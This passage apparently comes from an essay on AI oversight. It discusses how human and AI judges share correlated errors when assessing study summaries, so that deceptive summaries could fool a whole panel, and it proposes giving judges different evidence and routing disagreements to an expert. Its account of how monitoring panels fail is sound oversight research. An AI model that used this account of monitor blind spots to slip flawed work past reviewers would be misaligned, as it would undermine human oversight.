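Kohli leaves open whether a panel of people and AI models would do better. The experiment by Shi and colleagues on AI assistance allows a rough estimate. People working without help and the AI model were both wrong on about 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. The correlation between their errors is about 0.39, the same as the average for pairs of Kohli's AI judges. Some of this correlation probably arises because the tasks varied in difficulty, and the result might be different for deceptive summaries.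 It still suggests that a developer can't assume people and AI models will catch each other's mistakes, especially if the people consult the same models while they work.

Giving judges different evidence may help more than choosing different kinds of judge. If an AI model reads the whole study while people read only the summaries, it may find the omission that fooled them all. A majority vote would then discard the model's correct verdict. The developer could instead send the disagreement to a toxicologist, much as a critic in a debate directs a judge to a flaw. Honest judges disagree so often that the developer could afford this only for disagreements about checkable facts.
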